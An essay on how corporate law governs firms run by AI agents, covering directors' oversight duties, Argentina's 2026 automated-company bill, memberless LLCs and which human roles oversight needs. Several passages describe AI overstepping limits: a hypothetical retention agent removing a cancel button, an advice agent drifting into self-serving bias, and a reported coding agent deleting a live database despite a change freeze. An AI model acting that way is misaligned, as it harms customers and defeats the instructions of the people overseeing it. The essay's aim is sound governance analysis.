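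Montagnani and Passador sometimes describe the law as closer to their proposal than it is. They write that the *Marchand* court found Blue Bell's directors in breach of their duty, but the court decided only that the shareholder had alleged enough for the case to continue. They also say that directors can no longer defend themselves by claiming not to know how an AI system operates. In Delaware, directors often still can, because a claim based on what they should have known will usually fail. Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that directors "ought to know" about AI agents that staff use without approval. That argument may help show negligence under Australian law, but it would not establish a Caremark claim.

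Their proposal suits Germany better, because the law there requires managers to show the diligence of a prudent and conscientious businessperson and to monitor the company continuously. It is also useful elsewhere. For example, the literacy requirement would have helped the lender's directors ask where the auditor had planted the test errors and discover that the 10% miss rate was weak evidence of the miss rate on the hardest files. Montagnani and Passador recognize that firms may respond to new rules by producing documents that nobody uses. A board could meet all three dimensions on paper with a training course, a risk register and a fairness dashboard, and still know very little about its agents.

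### Loyalty when a vendor's aims or a system's goals diverge

The duty of loyalty applies most directly when a director or officer has a personal interest in an AI contract. If the chief executive owns part of the company that supplies the pricing agent, she should disclose this to the board. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law protects the contract if directors who know the material facts and have no stake in it approve it in good faith and without gross negligence.

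A vendor's interests can conflict with the lender's even if no director benefits. Suppose the vendor earns $20 for every loan, and the pricing agent offers slightly lower rates to 1,000 applicants who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If the lender loses $15 on each of these loans, the vendor earns $20,000 while the lender loses $15,000. The vendor is not normally the lender's fiduciary, so it may have no duty to avoid this unless the contract imposes one.

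The directors must therefore protect the lender's interests themselves. If they never ask how the vendor earns its money, they have probably been careless rather than disloyal. If they learn about the problem and keep the agent because the vendor's owner is a friend, they are disloyal. A prudent board would pay the vendor a fixed fee, or send a random sample of applications to a second pricing model and compare the profits.

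A system's goal sometimes diverges from the company's without anyone gaining from it. The retention agent that removed the cancel button had no interests of its own, so the directors have no conflict of interest to disclose. But once they learn what the agent is doing, they have to decide whether to let it continue.

Directors may keep the change if it is lawful, but if the law requires an easy way to cancel, they must provide one, even if the fines would be smaller than the extra revenue. In the second Boeing case, the court distinguished business risks, over which directors have discretion, from clear legal obligations, which they must obey, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. Loyalty to the company does not allow directors to break the law on its behalf, so they would breach their duty if they knowingly let a profit-maximizing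 agent treat fines as an ordinary cost.

Montagnani and Passador go further and would require directors, as part of their duty of loyalty, to weigh an AI system's efficiency against its ethical and social effects. In Delaware, the rule in *eBay v. Newmark* would mostly limit directors to considering effects that matter to the company's long-term value.

### Firms that advise clients, and the Two Sigma order

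A firm that gives investment advice also owes fiduciary duties to its clients. Under US federal law, an investment adviser must give advice in its clients' best interest and either remove its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for clients to give informed consent.

Suppose the lender opens an advisory service, and its AI agent learns from past cases which recommendations clients accept. Clients accept the lender's own investment products most often because the forms are already filled in, so the agent increasingly recommends those products. The clients are getting biased advice, even though nobody told the agent to favor the lender. The lender can't disclose a bias it hasn't found, so it would need to compare the agent's recommendations with what a neutral adviser would have suggested. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule requiring firms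 to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest created by such technology. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, but an adviser's ordinary duties still apply.

The SEC's January 2025 order against Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades with computer models, shows how such a firm can lose control of its models. According to the order, employees had identified weaknesses in some models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. Meanwhile, one employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments for clients that it otherwise would not have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. It also paid $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

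The problem in this case came from a person changing the models, not from the models acting on goals of their own, and the firm had known for years that its controls were inadequate. The lender could have the same problem if its staff could edit the pricing agent's instructions. A compliance agent that checked each loan against those instructions would find nothing wrong after someone had altered them. The lender would need to restrict who can change the instructions and send a record of each change to someone who cannot make changes.

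Two Sigma's legal position also differed from that of a Delaware board. Advisers must adopt and follow written compliance policies, and the SEC does not have to prove bad faith to penalize a firm that fails to do so. The SEC could therefore punish an automated adviser for weak controls that would not make its directors personally liable to shareholders.

The SEC also found that Two Sigma had violated a whistleblower protection rule by requiring departing employees to state that they had not filed complaints with government agencies. Such a requirement would be especially damaging at an automated firm, which has few employees who might notice a model behaving oddly. If an AI system also filters internal complaints, an employee's warning might never reach the board.

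### Relying on a system without human checks

Fagan expects the need for directors' oversight to decline as systems improve. Suppose a company sells tax advice, and an algorithm updates that advice whenever the tax code changes. Today the board might want human specialists to check the updates. If the algorithm becomes better than the specialists, Fagan argues, directors could probably fulfill their duties without those checks. They would only have to make sure that the algorithm remained better than people, perhaps by confirming that the software was up to date.

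Delaware law leaves room for much of this. It requires a good-faith system of monitoring, but no case requires people to reread the work. Directors may also rely on advice, as long as they do not agree in advance to be bound by it. The Court of Chancery repeated this distinction in October 2026 in a case about a company's failure to keep an accurate stock ledger. National Law Review's *Chancery Declines to Award Remedy for Failure to Maintain Stock Ledger* summarizes the case.

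Fagan also cites an older case, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, for the principle that managers may trust their subordinates if they have good-faith reasons to. But the *Caremark* court rejected the broad reading of *Graham*, under which directors need no reporting system until something makes them suspicious. The lender's directors would therefore need some way to learn that the compliance agent had stopped working well.

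They could not learn this by confirming that the software is up to date, because an update can make a system worse. The comparison with a calculator is also weaker than it looks. We trust calculators because arithmetic has definite answers and its rules do not change. Tax law does change, so an algorithm that has been right for ten years may apply a law passed yesterday incorrectly, and they could not detect that error from its past accuracy.

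An algorithm that is better than people on average may not be enough either. Suppose human specialists make mistakes on 300 of 10,000 tax returns, and the algorithm on only 100. The specialists' mistakes are mostly unrelated, but all 100 of the algorithm's mistakes come from misapplying one rule on child benefits, so they affect the same kind of family. The company is still better off using the algorithm. But one test case that included a child benefit could have prevented all 100 errors, so having no test at all would be hard to excuse.

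A company also needs to know how often the algorithm and people are each wrong to know that the algorithm remains better, and this requires an independent way to establish the right answers. If it dismissed its last tax specialist five years ago, it may have nobody who can do this. Fagan accepts that boards will remain necessary while people are competitive at monitoring. Another system could provide the independent check in some cases. The argument is therefore a good one against reading every file, but directors would still have to arrange for someone or something to keep testing the algorithm.

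### What the lender's board should do

Under Delaware law, the lender's directors have a duty of oversight. The table separates what would probably satisfy that duty from what would be prudent. The lender itself must also obey lending and consumer law, which may require much more.

| | Probably enough for the duty of oversight | Prudent |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the board | Regular reports on compliance with lending law | Complaints, regulators' letters and staff warnings as well, by a route that no agent filters |
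| Who tests the compliance agent | Nobody in particular, provided that the board makes a good-faith effort to monitor compliance | Someone independent of both the vendor and the officer who runs the agent |
| Which warnings require action | Evidence the directors actually receive that the lender is breaking the law, or that its monitoring is failing | Any change that crosses a limit set in advance |
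| What the lender records | No prescribed record, though minutes help directors prove good faith | The directors' questions, their decision, the reasons for it and the date for checking the result |

Matera recommends putting a named manager in charge of the system, with regular reports to the board and periodic reviews of the system's performance. At the lender, this could be the chief risk officer. The board should not rely on her alone for information, because she would be reporting on her own work. It could also have a customer-service employee directly send the audit committee a random monthly sample of 20 complaints, taken before any agent has sorted them.

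An internal auditor could run the tests, or an outside firm could if it used different models. Every quarter, the tester might plant 100 errors in loan files, mostly in difficult cases, and have someone reread 500 ordinary files. Errors that the compliance and credit agents share would show up mainly in the rereading. The board should see the results of both tests and be told what the tester could not examine.

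Recent efforts to audit AI developers would cover only part of this work. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers. Six technology companies and President Trump signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A good audit of a developer could help the lender choose a model, but it would not show how that model treats self-employed applicants under the lender's own credit policy.

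The board should decide in advance which warnings require action, since a profitable quarter makes it easier to explain a warning away. It might require the chief risk officer to report within two days if the compliance agent's alerts fall by a third or complaints rise by a third. After a confirmed charge above the legal maximum, the pricing agent should stop making new offers until someone has found the cause. These numbers are illustrative. If the limits are too tight, the directors will receive warnings every week and learn to ignore them.

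When a warning arrives, the directors need to make a decision. It doesn't have to be the best one, since courts in oversight cases don't usually second-guess the timing or success of a board's response. The minutes should record what the directors knew. "The board reviewed the AI compliance report" would help them very little. It would be better to record that alerts had fallen from 22 to 8 per 1,000 files, that a director asked whether the credit agent had really improved, and that the board ordered a rereading of 500 files by the end of the month. The minutes of the next meeting should then record what the rereading found.

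## Companies designed to run without people

The recommendations for the lender's board all assume that its members are people. A legislature could drop that requirement, and a clever lawyer may already be able to avoid it. If a human role then disappears, it existed only because the law required it. Any role that reappears in another part of the company's design may be harder to do without.

### The rules that require a human being

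Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person and allows a board of just one. Section 155 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires only that at least one director be a natural person, who can be as young as 16. The other directors may be companies. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule that would bar companies from most directorships, but ministers did not bring it into force for years.

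Both rules ensure that a human holds the office, but not that she does much. A founder could hire someone who sits on fifty boards and signs whatever the agents send her. She would still owe the company a director's full duties, so a court would have somebody to question and perhaps disqualify.

Some critics of the Delaware rule have reasons unrelated to AI. In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson proposed letting shareholders hire a professional firm to serve as the whole board. If Delaware allowed this, the vendor of an AI system could become a director. Shareholders could then sue a defendant that, unlike the software, has assets and a reputation to protect.

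Neither rule covers the American limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like in a contract called the operating agreement.

### The company with no members

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this freedom might let software control a company by itself. His route has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC with herself as the only member.
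2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers money or other property to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

The company could still own property, make contracts and go to court. The program would in effect have these powers too, although no law had made it a person.

The doubts mostly concern the last step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule, because the Act lists the rules an agreement cannot change and this one is not on the list. Delaware's statute is less promising, because under it a memberless company generally dissolves unless someone, such as the last member's executor,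 arranges for a new member.

Matthew Scherer rejects Bayern's reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019). The 90 days do look more like time to find a new member than permission to operate without one. The agreement would also be a strange contract, because once the founder left, no member would remain to complain if the company broke it.

Bayern has a fallback in which two LLCs are each other's only member, so each always has a member without needing a human one. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thinks such arrangements are possible in most countries and warns that they would suit criminals especially well. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. They also compete for registrations, so a company that one state bans could move to another.

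In practice, a memberless lender would have difficulty operating without people, because a bank would normally ask which human controls the account and a licensing authority would want to examine whoever ran the business. But a company that sold software and took payment in cryptocurrency might avoid both banking and lending rules.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay are more welcoming. In *Law could recognize nonhuman AI-led corporate entities* (2023), they argue that putting an AI system inside a company could reduce bad behavior because people could take legal action against the company. They would also build legal knowledge into AI agents and train other AI systems to check compliance. But legal action against the company helps a victim only if the company has money, and the compliance systems could make the same mistakes as the agents. The founder would have set the objective before she left,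 and any later correction would have to come from a court or regulator.

### What Argentina's bill requires

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted a "non-human corporation" in the *Financial Times*. AI agents or robots would operate it, and human shareholders would be optional, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). His government had just sent the Senate a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. In elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*, an official gives the example of an algorithm that writes news articles and sells them to a newspaper. He says the company "is a robot" and has no people, although somebody developed it.

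The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is more modest. Article 14 applies to a company of any ordinary type that does business through AI agents or other autonomous systems and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automated" in its name. It is liable, with its own assets, for harm its systems cause to others.

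Press accounts differ on how many people such a company would still involve. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes a company that AI agents own and operate, with no shareholders at all. That conflicts with article 1, which requires one or more persons to agree to contribute to the company, and article 10, which requires the bylaws to identify its members. But a member can be another company, and article 24 lets one single-member company own another. Milei was therefore right that a company's immediate shareholders need not be human. He also said that companies would have to disclose their ultimate owners, who would normally be people.

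The bill gives legal personality to the company (article 3) but not to its software (article 14), as Infobae's *Nueva ley de sociedades comerciales* (2026) correctly describes. Some critics, including the lawyer Pablo Serdán in El Destape's *Empresas sin empleados, dueños invisibles y justicia offshore*, mistakenly believe that it makes AI systems legal persons. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) describes the bill in the same way as Serdán.

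Reports differ on who could sit on the board. The news outlet CNA reports that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations. The administrator could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the outcome. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the bill as sent to the Senate even allowed boards made up of AI agents.

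Article 14 does not mention the board. Article 11 requires the main types of company to publish their administrators' names, and article 16 makes administrators personally liable for the debts of a company formed for a criminal purpose. Both provisions make more sense if administrators are human, but neither expressly requires them to be. CNA interviewed outside lawyers and Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, so its account is probably closer to what the drafters intended. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told CNA that removing human agency entirely would be "too wild a first step".

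The bill's other new form is the decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. Its rules run as software on a blockchain, a digital ledger that many computers share, and its members can hold tokens instead of shares. According to MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, a company that uses blockchain only for records or administration would not qualify as a DAO.

The draft is clearer about human roles in the DAO, the company form that sounds most autonomous. Under Article 260, a DAO's administrators must be human, and the company must register their appointment. A DAO also needs a promoter, who signs its founding document. The Next Web reports that the promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That liability ends once the company is properly registered, so a customer who suffers a loss two years later could not rely on it. If money-laundering rules apply, the DAO must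 also have a human compliance officer.

For DAOs, the bill lets the authorities demand even the secret parts of the software with a court order. Critics such as El Destape therefore also overstate their case when they warn that trade secrecy would prevent the state from examining a company's algorithms. The authorities would still need a reason to request the software and someone able to understand it.

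### Milei, Harari and the question of who pays

Yuval Noah Harari's argument about prison was one of several objections to the plan. Milei had compared the plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he says showed what limited liability could make possible. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. According to The Next Web, he warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". Batavia was the Dutch name for the city built on Jayakarta's ruins.

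The history of the Dutch East India Company is a better argument for strong outside control of companies, whoever manages them, than for a rule that companies must have people in charge. People ran the company, and its directors and governors could have gone to prison. It acted as it did because the Dutch state had given it the power to wage war and did little to restrain it.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, objected that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. He was arguing against making AI systems legal persons, which article 14 does not do.

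Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named company to pursue. That is true if the alternative is software that nobody owns, but if the automated lender is already a company, regulators have its name and address. Article 14 would add the word "Automated", which might warn borrowers that they are unlikely to reach a person.

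Milei cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so the DAO's token holders might have had to pay for its failures. Registering as a company would also protect them from that liability. Milei considers this protection a precondition for businesses in which AI acts on its own judgment. He may be right that few people would invest without it, but the protection also leaves victims with fewer people to sue.

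Under article 14, victims can collect only from the company. Infobae questions how much they could collect, since an automated business might own little except its computers. This is the judgment-proof problem, and article 14 doesn't require insurance or a bond to address it.

Duprat defends the bill in *Ley General de Sociedades*, where he writes that nobody may keep the profits and unfairly push the losses onto others. Article 3 gives him some support. It lets a court disregard the company's separate personality and hold its owners liable if they used the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights, even without proof that they meant to cause harm. But if an honest owner puts $10,000 into a company whose agent then costs its customers $1 million by mistake, a court might well decide that she had not misused the company, and the customers would recover almost nothing.

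### The bill's progress in 2026

Senators raised the same problem. A committee began discussing the bill on June 24 and, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Senado*, resumed the debate on August 11. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, then negotiated a change to win over allied parties. It would require every automated company to have identifiable humans responsible for it, even if algorithms made some of its decisions. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, helped draft the new wording, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*.

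Over thirty civil-society organizations wanted more than an amendment and asked the Senate to delete article 14 and all the articles on DAOs, as C5N's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs* reports. They feared that a legal representative would be formally responsible for decisions made by software, which could put her in a moral crumple zone. Bullrich's amendment would remove that danger only if the responsible person also had the information and power to stop the agents. A separate proposal in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also regulate automated companies, and its title includes the phrase "human responsibility".

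The government's bill had not become law by December 2026. The companies registry had introduced some other parts of the reform by resolution, such as letting a company use an electronic address as its registered office, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). Milei called Congress into special session from December 1 to 31 to consider eleven items, but the list in Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) does not include the companies bill. Both chambers may take up only the listed subjects, according to El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026), so Congress could not pass the bill that month unless Milei added it.

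The most ambitious government proposal for companies without people kept human administrators for DAOs from the start, and its sponsors were adding responsible humans to automated companies before any vote. This is weak evidence that such people are necessary, because the sponsors needed votes and may have given up something they thought would work. It does suggest that legislators find it hard to accept a company with nobody to blame.

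### AI directors and AI managers

Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's companies registry, says in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that he would go further than the bill and give AI systems legal personality so that the state could regulate them. He also says the press has exaggerated the bill's effects.

In the United States, a note in the *UC Law Journal* discusses optional AI directors. Suppose Delaware allowed them and the lender's shareholders elected an AI system to one of five board seats. The shareholders would still set the lender's objectives through the directors they elected, and the four human directors could outvote the AI system. If the shareholders filled all five seats with AI systems, they would have to do the checking themselves or pay an auditor to do it.

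Paying damages would be a problem even with one AI director, unless the law required its vendor or an insurer to cover them. It would be simpler to elect the vendor itself as director, which Bainbridge and Henderson's proposal might allow.

Delaware's duty of oversight would also need some adjustment, since it depends on whether directors knew they were failing to do their job. An AI director's logs might be better evidence than a human director's memory. But a court would have to decide what it means for such a system to know something, and whether two copies that had read different reports knew the same things.

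Making AI directors optional protects investors, who can buy shares in another company. It does less for borrowers, who never agreed to AI directors and may not know their lender has them. A legislature could reasonably let shareholders accept their own risk from bad decisions but require insurance for harm to everyone else.

An article in the *Northwestern University Law Review* discusses AI managers. Allowing them would require less new law, because the lender's agents can already do most of a manager's work under the board's direction. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A loan contract made by the pricing agent can therefore bind the lender even if the agent is not legally a manager.

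Giving the agent the title of chief lending officer would add little to its powers. The board would still set the agent's objective and supervise it, the lender would pay for most of its mistakes, and there would still be a human one level above it.

### The A-corp

Anyone who sues over an AI system's conduct first has to identify the system. According to iProfesional, the Buenos Aires researchers warn that AI systems can be copied and can run in many places at once, which makes controls designed for people hard to apply. *How to Count AIs* proposes the "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, as a solution. AI systems would run the A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and appear in court.

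For example, if a thousand copies of a credit agent worked for one A-corp, a rejected applicant could sue the A-corp without finding out which copy had read his file, and the court could take any damages from its account. A lender could also check the A-corp's record before hiring it, even if the A-corp had replaced its model twice since its last job.

The A-corp is a good solution to the problem of identification, but only a partial one to the problem of payment. If the systems in charge try to keep the A-corp's property, the threat of losing it may deter them. But they could move the money to a second A-corp before a customer sued the first. The law would need to require minimum assets or insurance and provide some way to trace transfers.

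An A-corp's objective depends on who controls it. If people own it and can replace its AI managers, it otherwise resembles an ordinary company. If the law let the systems choose goals that nobody could overrule, it would grant them the standing that they lack under premise 4 of the constitutive argument. A legislature could do that, but the fact that a system is easier to sue is not a reason to let it choose its own goals. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama quoted by CNA, suggests a narrower measure, in which Argentina's bill would give AI agents a digital identity for dealing with people and companies. That would help customers trace an agent without changing who sets its goals.

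The table compares the designs. The entry for Argentina's automated company follows the draft before Bullrich's amendment.

| Design | Who sets the objective | Who checks | Who pays for harm | Where a human reappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC with no members | The founder, once, in the operating agreement | Courts and regulators | The company, from its own assets | As founder, then outside the company |
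| Argentina's automated company | The members, through the bylaws | The administrators | The company, from its own assets | Behind any member companies and probably as administrator |
| Argentina's DAO | The founding document and the software's rules, with votes where those allow them | Human administrators | The company, with the promoter also liable until registration | As administrator and promoter |
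| Corporation with AI directors | The shareholders, through the board they elect | Any human directors, the shareholders and auditors | The company, plus a vendor or insurer if the law requires one | As shareholder |
| Corporation with AI managers | The board | The board and its auditors | The company | As director |
| A-corp | Its owners, unless the law lets its AI systems choose | Courts, customers and any owners | The A-corp, from its own property | As owner, if the law requires one |

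### Orphan, Inc.

Suppose a legislature allowed a company to operate without any of these people. Orphan, Inc. is an imaginary lender with no shareholders, directors or employees. Its founder gave it $2 million and a one-sentence purpose, to provide affordable loans for home repairs, and then died. Its agents lend well, and ten years later it has $12 million and owes no one a dividend.

Orphan can do most of what the other lender does. It can buy a compliance agent from a different vendor and hire an outside auditor. If it overcharges 1,000 customers by $200 each, it can easily refund the $200,000. None of this requires a person inside the company if the agents do their jobs well.

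Deciding what to do with the $10 million Orphan has earned is harder. It could lower its rates until it makes no profit, expand into another country, or save the money for a recession. All three plans fit the founder's sentence, so the agents cannot choose among them by reading it more carefully. At an ordinary lender, the board could choose and the shareholders could replace the board, but no one can overrule Orphan's agents.

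Orphan has no owners whose wishes its agents could ignore, but somebody would still need the power to object if the agents spent $5 million on a marble headquarters. Not every company may need shareholders, since charities already manage without them. But charities have human trustees or directors, and a public official such as a state attorney general can usually go to court if they misuse the money.

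Fiduciary duties would not fill this gap, because Orphan has no directors to owe them and no shareholders to enforce them. In Delaware, creditors can sue on a company's behalf once it is insolvent, but by then the $12 million would be gone. The legislature could put an official in charge of enforcing Orphan's purpose, with access to its records and the power to stop its agents. The official would have to decide what counts as an affordable loan, and her decisions would gradually become part of Orphan's objective.

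Someone would also need the power to close Orphan. The owners of an ordinary company can dissolve it when its business no longer makes sense, but Orphan could continue as long as it could pay for its computers, even if most homeowners had found cheaper loans elsewhere. Argentina's bill would dissolve a DAO whose main software could never run again, but that wouldn't apply to Orphan, whose software still works. A judge could order Orphan to close if the statute provided grounds and someone were entitled to bring the case.

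## How much of human oversight the three arguments support

Orphan had no one entitled to choose between possible purposes, object to its agents' spending or close the company. Most advice to firms is to reserve far more than these three powers for people. Koch and Wellbrock propose a "Human Responsibility Core" of eight roles: goal-setting, contextual judgement, value judgement, approval, exception handling, relationship management, liability and continuous improvement. For example, an agent may check an invoice, but the finance department remains responsible for booking and paying it.

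They wrote for small and medium-sized companies that are adopting agents now, and they say their preference for retraining staff over dismissing them is partly normative. Their list may be good advice for such companies today, but that doesn't mean all eight roles would remain at a lender whose agents outperform every employee.

### Eight roles and three questions

The table covers three questions about each role at the lender. The last column describes current law, and a "person" in that column can be a company where noted.

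| Role | Would a better system remove the reason for a human? | Does the act need a particular party's standing? | Does the law attach it to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | No | Yes, the owners' or their representatives' | Yes, in Delaware through a human board |
| Contextual judgement | Yes, if the system can get the information | No | Generally not |
| Value judgement | Only where the firm has already settled its values | Yes, where it has not | Sometimes, as when a trustee chooses between beneficiaries |
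| Approval | Yes for checking, no for authorizing | Only for authorizing | For some acts, such as a merger |
| Exception handling | Mostly | Only if the exception departs from policy | In part, where a person must be able to intervene |
| Relationship management | Only for customers who don't mind | No | Generally not |
| Liability | No | No | Yes, but often to a company |
| Continuous improvement | Yes, unless it changes the goal | Only if it changes the goal | Generally not, though directors must act on serious warnings |

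Goal-setting remains a human role because a forecast of what the owners want, however accurate, is not their decision. The role may involve little work, since one vote can authorize years of lending.

Contextual judgement is a capacity, so it justifies keeping a human only while the agent lacks it. An underwriter may know that a restaurant's accounts look bad because roadworks closed its street for four months. If the lender gives the credit agent the city's roadworks records and the agent learns to use them, this reason for keeping the underwriter disappears.

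Value judgements require a human only in some cases. Suppose a borrower misses payments while caring for a sick parent. If the board has adopted a policy of giving carers three months' grace, an agent can apply it. If the board has never considered hardship, somebody with standing has to decide how much profit the lender will give up. They could settle thousands of cases with one policy instead of deciding each case separately.

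Approval can mean checking for mistakes, as when a loan officer signs off on each loan, or binding the company, as when a board approves a merger. One test is whether the approval would still matter if everyone knew the decision was right. The loan officer's signature would add nothing, but the merger would still be invalid without the board's approval.

Exceptions also differ in whether a better system could handle them. Koch and Wellbrock describe a customer-service agent that must escalate complaints, legal threats, price exceptions and requests for personal data. A better system could handle a data request by itself, but a price below the minimum in the lender's policy needs someone with authority to depart from that policy. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act will also require that a person be able to intervene in credit assessment, however good the system is.

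None of the three arguments supports reserving relationship management for people. A widow who calls about her husband's loan may want to talk to a person, and a more sympathetic machine would not give her that. But this is a preference, and other customers may prefer a machine that answers at 3 a.m. and doesn't judge them. A lender can keep a few people for customers who ask to speak to one, and need not keep as many if fewer ask each year.

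Better agents would lead to fewer claims, but liability remains however good the agents are. A company can be the party that pays, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* showed. A human is needed only for consequences that a company cannot bear, such as prison.

Continuous improvement mostly depends on capacity too. An agent might notice that applicants misread a form, and rewrite it. But improvement requires a measure of what is better. An agent that began judging forms by how much customers overpaid would have changed the lender's goal.

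A list from software engineering mixes its reasons in the same way. In *Problem Reductions at Scale*, Pan, An and Liu (2026) used coding agents to build a library that converts hard computational problems into one another. After about three months, it had 190 problem types and 265 conversion rules. Under the heading "What Cannot Be Delegated", they reserve four tasks for people: choosing which conversions to add, verifying the algorithms, constructing the standard examples and authorizing changes to the code. They reserve verification because models reason poorly about hard problems. They also want a human with long-term memory to be responsible for code changes, which combines a claim about accountability with one about what models can remember. They may be right about all four tasks today, but a stronger model could take over at least the verification.

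### Ghanem's shorter list

Ghanem excludes whatever independent models, ordinary programs and formal proofs can do, which leaves a shorter list of three functions: authority over the specification, accountability, and the power to halt the system as a last resort. None of them requires a person to approve individual actions.

Specification authority covers goal-setting and the value judgements that a firm has not yet settled. Accountability includes liability and also requires someone who can explain the firm's decisions. Ghanem limits the claim about accountability to current law and governance and accepts that a jurisdiction could choose otherwise.

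The three functions come with more work than their names suggest. Ghanem's framework always leaves certain decisions to people:

- changing the specification or the limits on what agents may do;
- accepting the risk that remains after all precautions;
- retraining or replacing a model;
- disabling a control;
- signing off on an incident.

The argument from standing supports reserving changes to the specification and the acceptance of risk for humans, because both are choices made on the firm's behalf. It is less clear why replacing a model must always be a human decision. Ghanem's reason is that an attacker could exploit the change. That risk calls for an independent check, but a machine might be able to do it. A human decision is easier to justify if the new model might interpret the lender's goal differently, as an updated pricing agent could.

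### Where approval is still useful

For all other actions, Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much autonomy to allow: how much harm a mistake would do, how easily the firm can undo it, whether a person has time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could manipulate the inputs. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important because it "converts an error into a cost".

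An agent may act with no human involvement if its mistakes do little harm, the firm can undo them quickly and automatically, an independent check exists, and manipulation is unlikely. If a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, a person should approve the action, provided there is time for an informed review. If no good independent check exists and the stakes or the risk of manipulation are high, the agent should only advise.

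A 2025 incident shows why reversibility matters. A coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to freeze changes, but the company recovered the data from a saved copy. The agent's vendor then separated test data from live data, improved its tools for undoing changes and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

Ghanem designed the rule for software security, but it also gives sensible results at the lender. The pricing agent can quote rates without approval because the lender can easily withdraw a quote and check it against the legal cap. Paying out $300,000 for a house is hard to undo, and the lender usually has a day to review it, so the rule requires a person's approval.

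That could mean thousands of approvals a month. Ghanem hypothesizes that at high volume, auditing a sample of actions taken within fixed limits catches more errors than approving every action, because people who approve all day stop reading. Nobody has tested this directly. The lender might do better to make mistakes easier to undo, so that fewer decisions need a person's approval. It could hold each payment for a day while a separate program matches the account to the seller, and keep a refused applicant's quoted rate open for 30 days while a different model reconsiders the file.

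### Whether the halt is a separate role

Ghanem argues for a last-resort halt because an attacker who corrupts the model behind all of a firm's agents also corrupts every check that uses that model. The power to stop the agents must therefore lie outside the model. This supports an independent halt, but it doesn't show that a human must control it, since a simple program could stop the agents.

People are needed to set the threshold. Suppose the lender's program stops all payments once 1 in 500 fails an account check. A false alarm could leave 40 families unable to complete a house purchase that day, while a looser threshold could let a fraud run for another hour. Choosing between these harms means deciding what the lender is willing to risk, so the choice belongs to whoever has the authority to set the lender's objectives. Explaining the choice afterwards is part of accountability.

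The halt therefore follows from the other two functions, together with the technical requirement that it be independent of the agents. A board that cannot stop its agents cannot really change their goal, and an officer who could not have stopped them has a good excuse when something goes wrong.

It can still be a separate *job*. The lender might let a night-shift employee stop all payments without letting her change the credit policy, and a regulator may be able to close a lender it has no right to run. The employee's authority comes from the board and the regulator's from the legislature, so neither case gives a new reason to require a human.

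### How checking shrinks as agents improve

The formula that Li and colleagues give for the longest interval between checks,

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

shows how quickly routine checking could decline. As before, p is the minimum reliability of each step, and τ is the required chance that a whole stretch between checks contains no error. The table sets τ at 0.5. Its last column shows how many randomly chosen steps a tester would need to examine, finding no errors, to be 95% confident that p is at least as high as claimed. That column assumes that errors in the sampled steps are independent.

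| p | Steps between checks | Checks in 10,000 steps | Error-free steps needed to support p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 770 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 148 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 15 | 2,995 |

When the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the interval between checks grows about tenfold. At p = 0.999, the lender would need only 15 checks in 10,000 steps. But it would first need far more testing to justify that figure, and would have to repeat the testing whenever the vendor changed the model. The extra testing is worthwhile for a lender whose agents take millions of steps a month. A small firm might never collect enough evidence to justify the longer interval.

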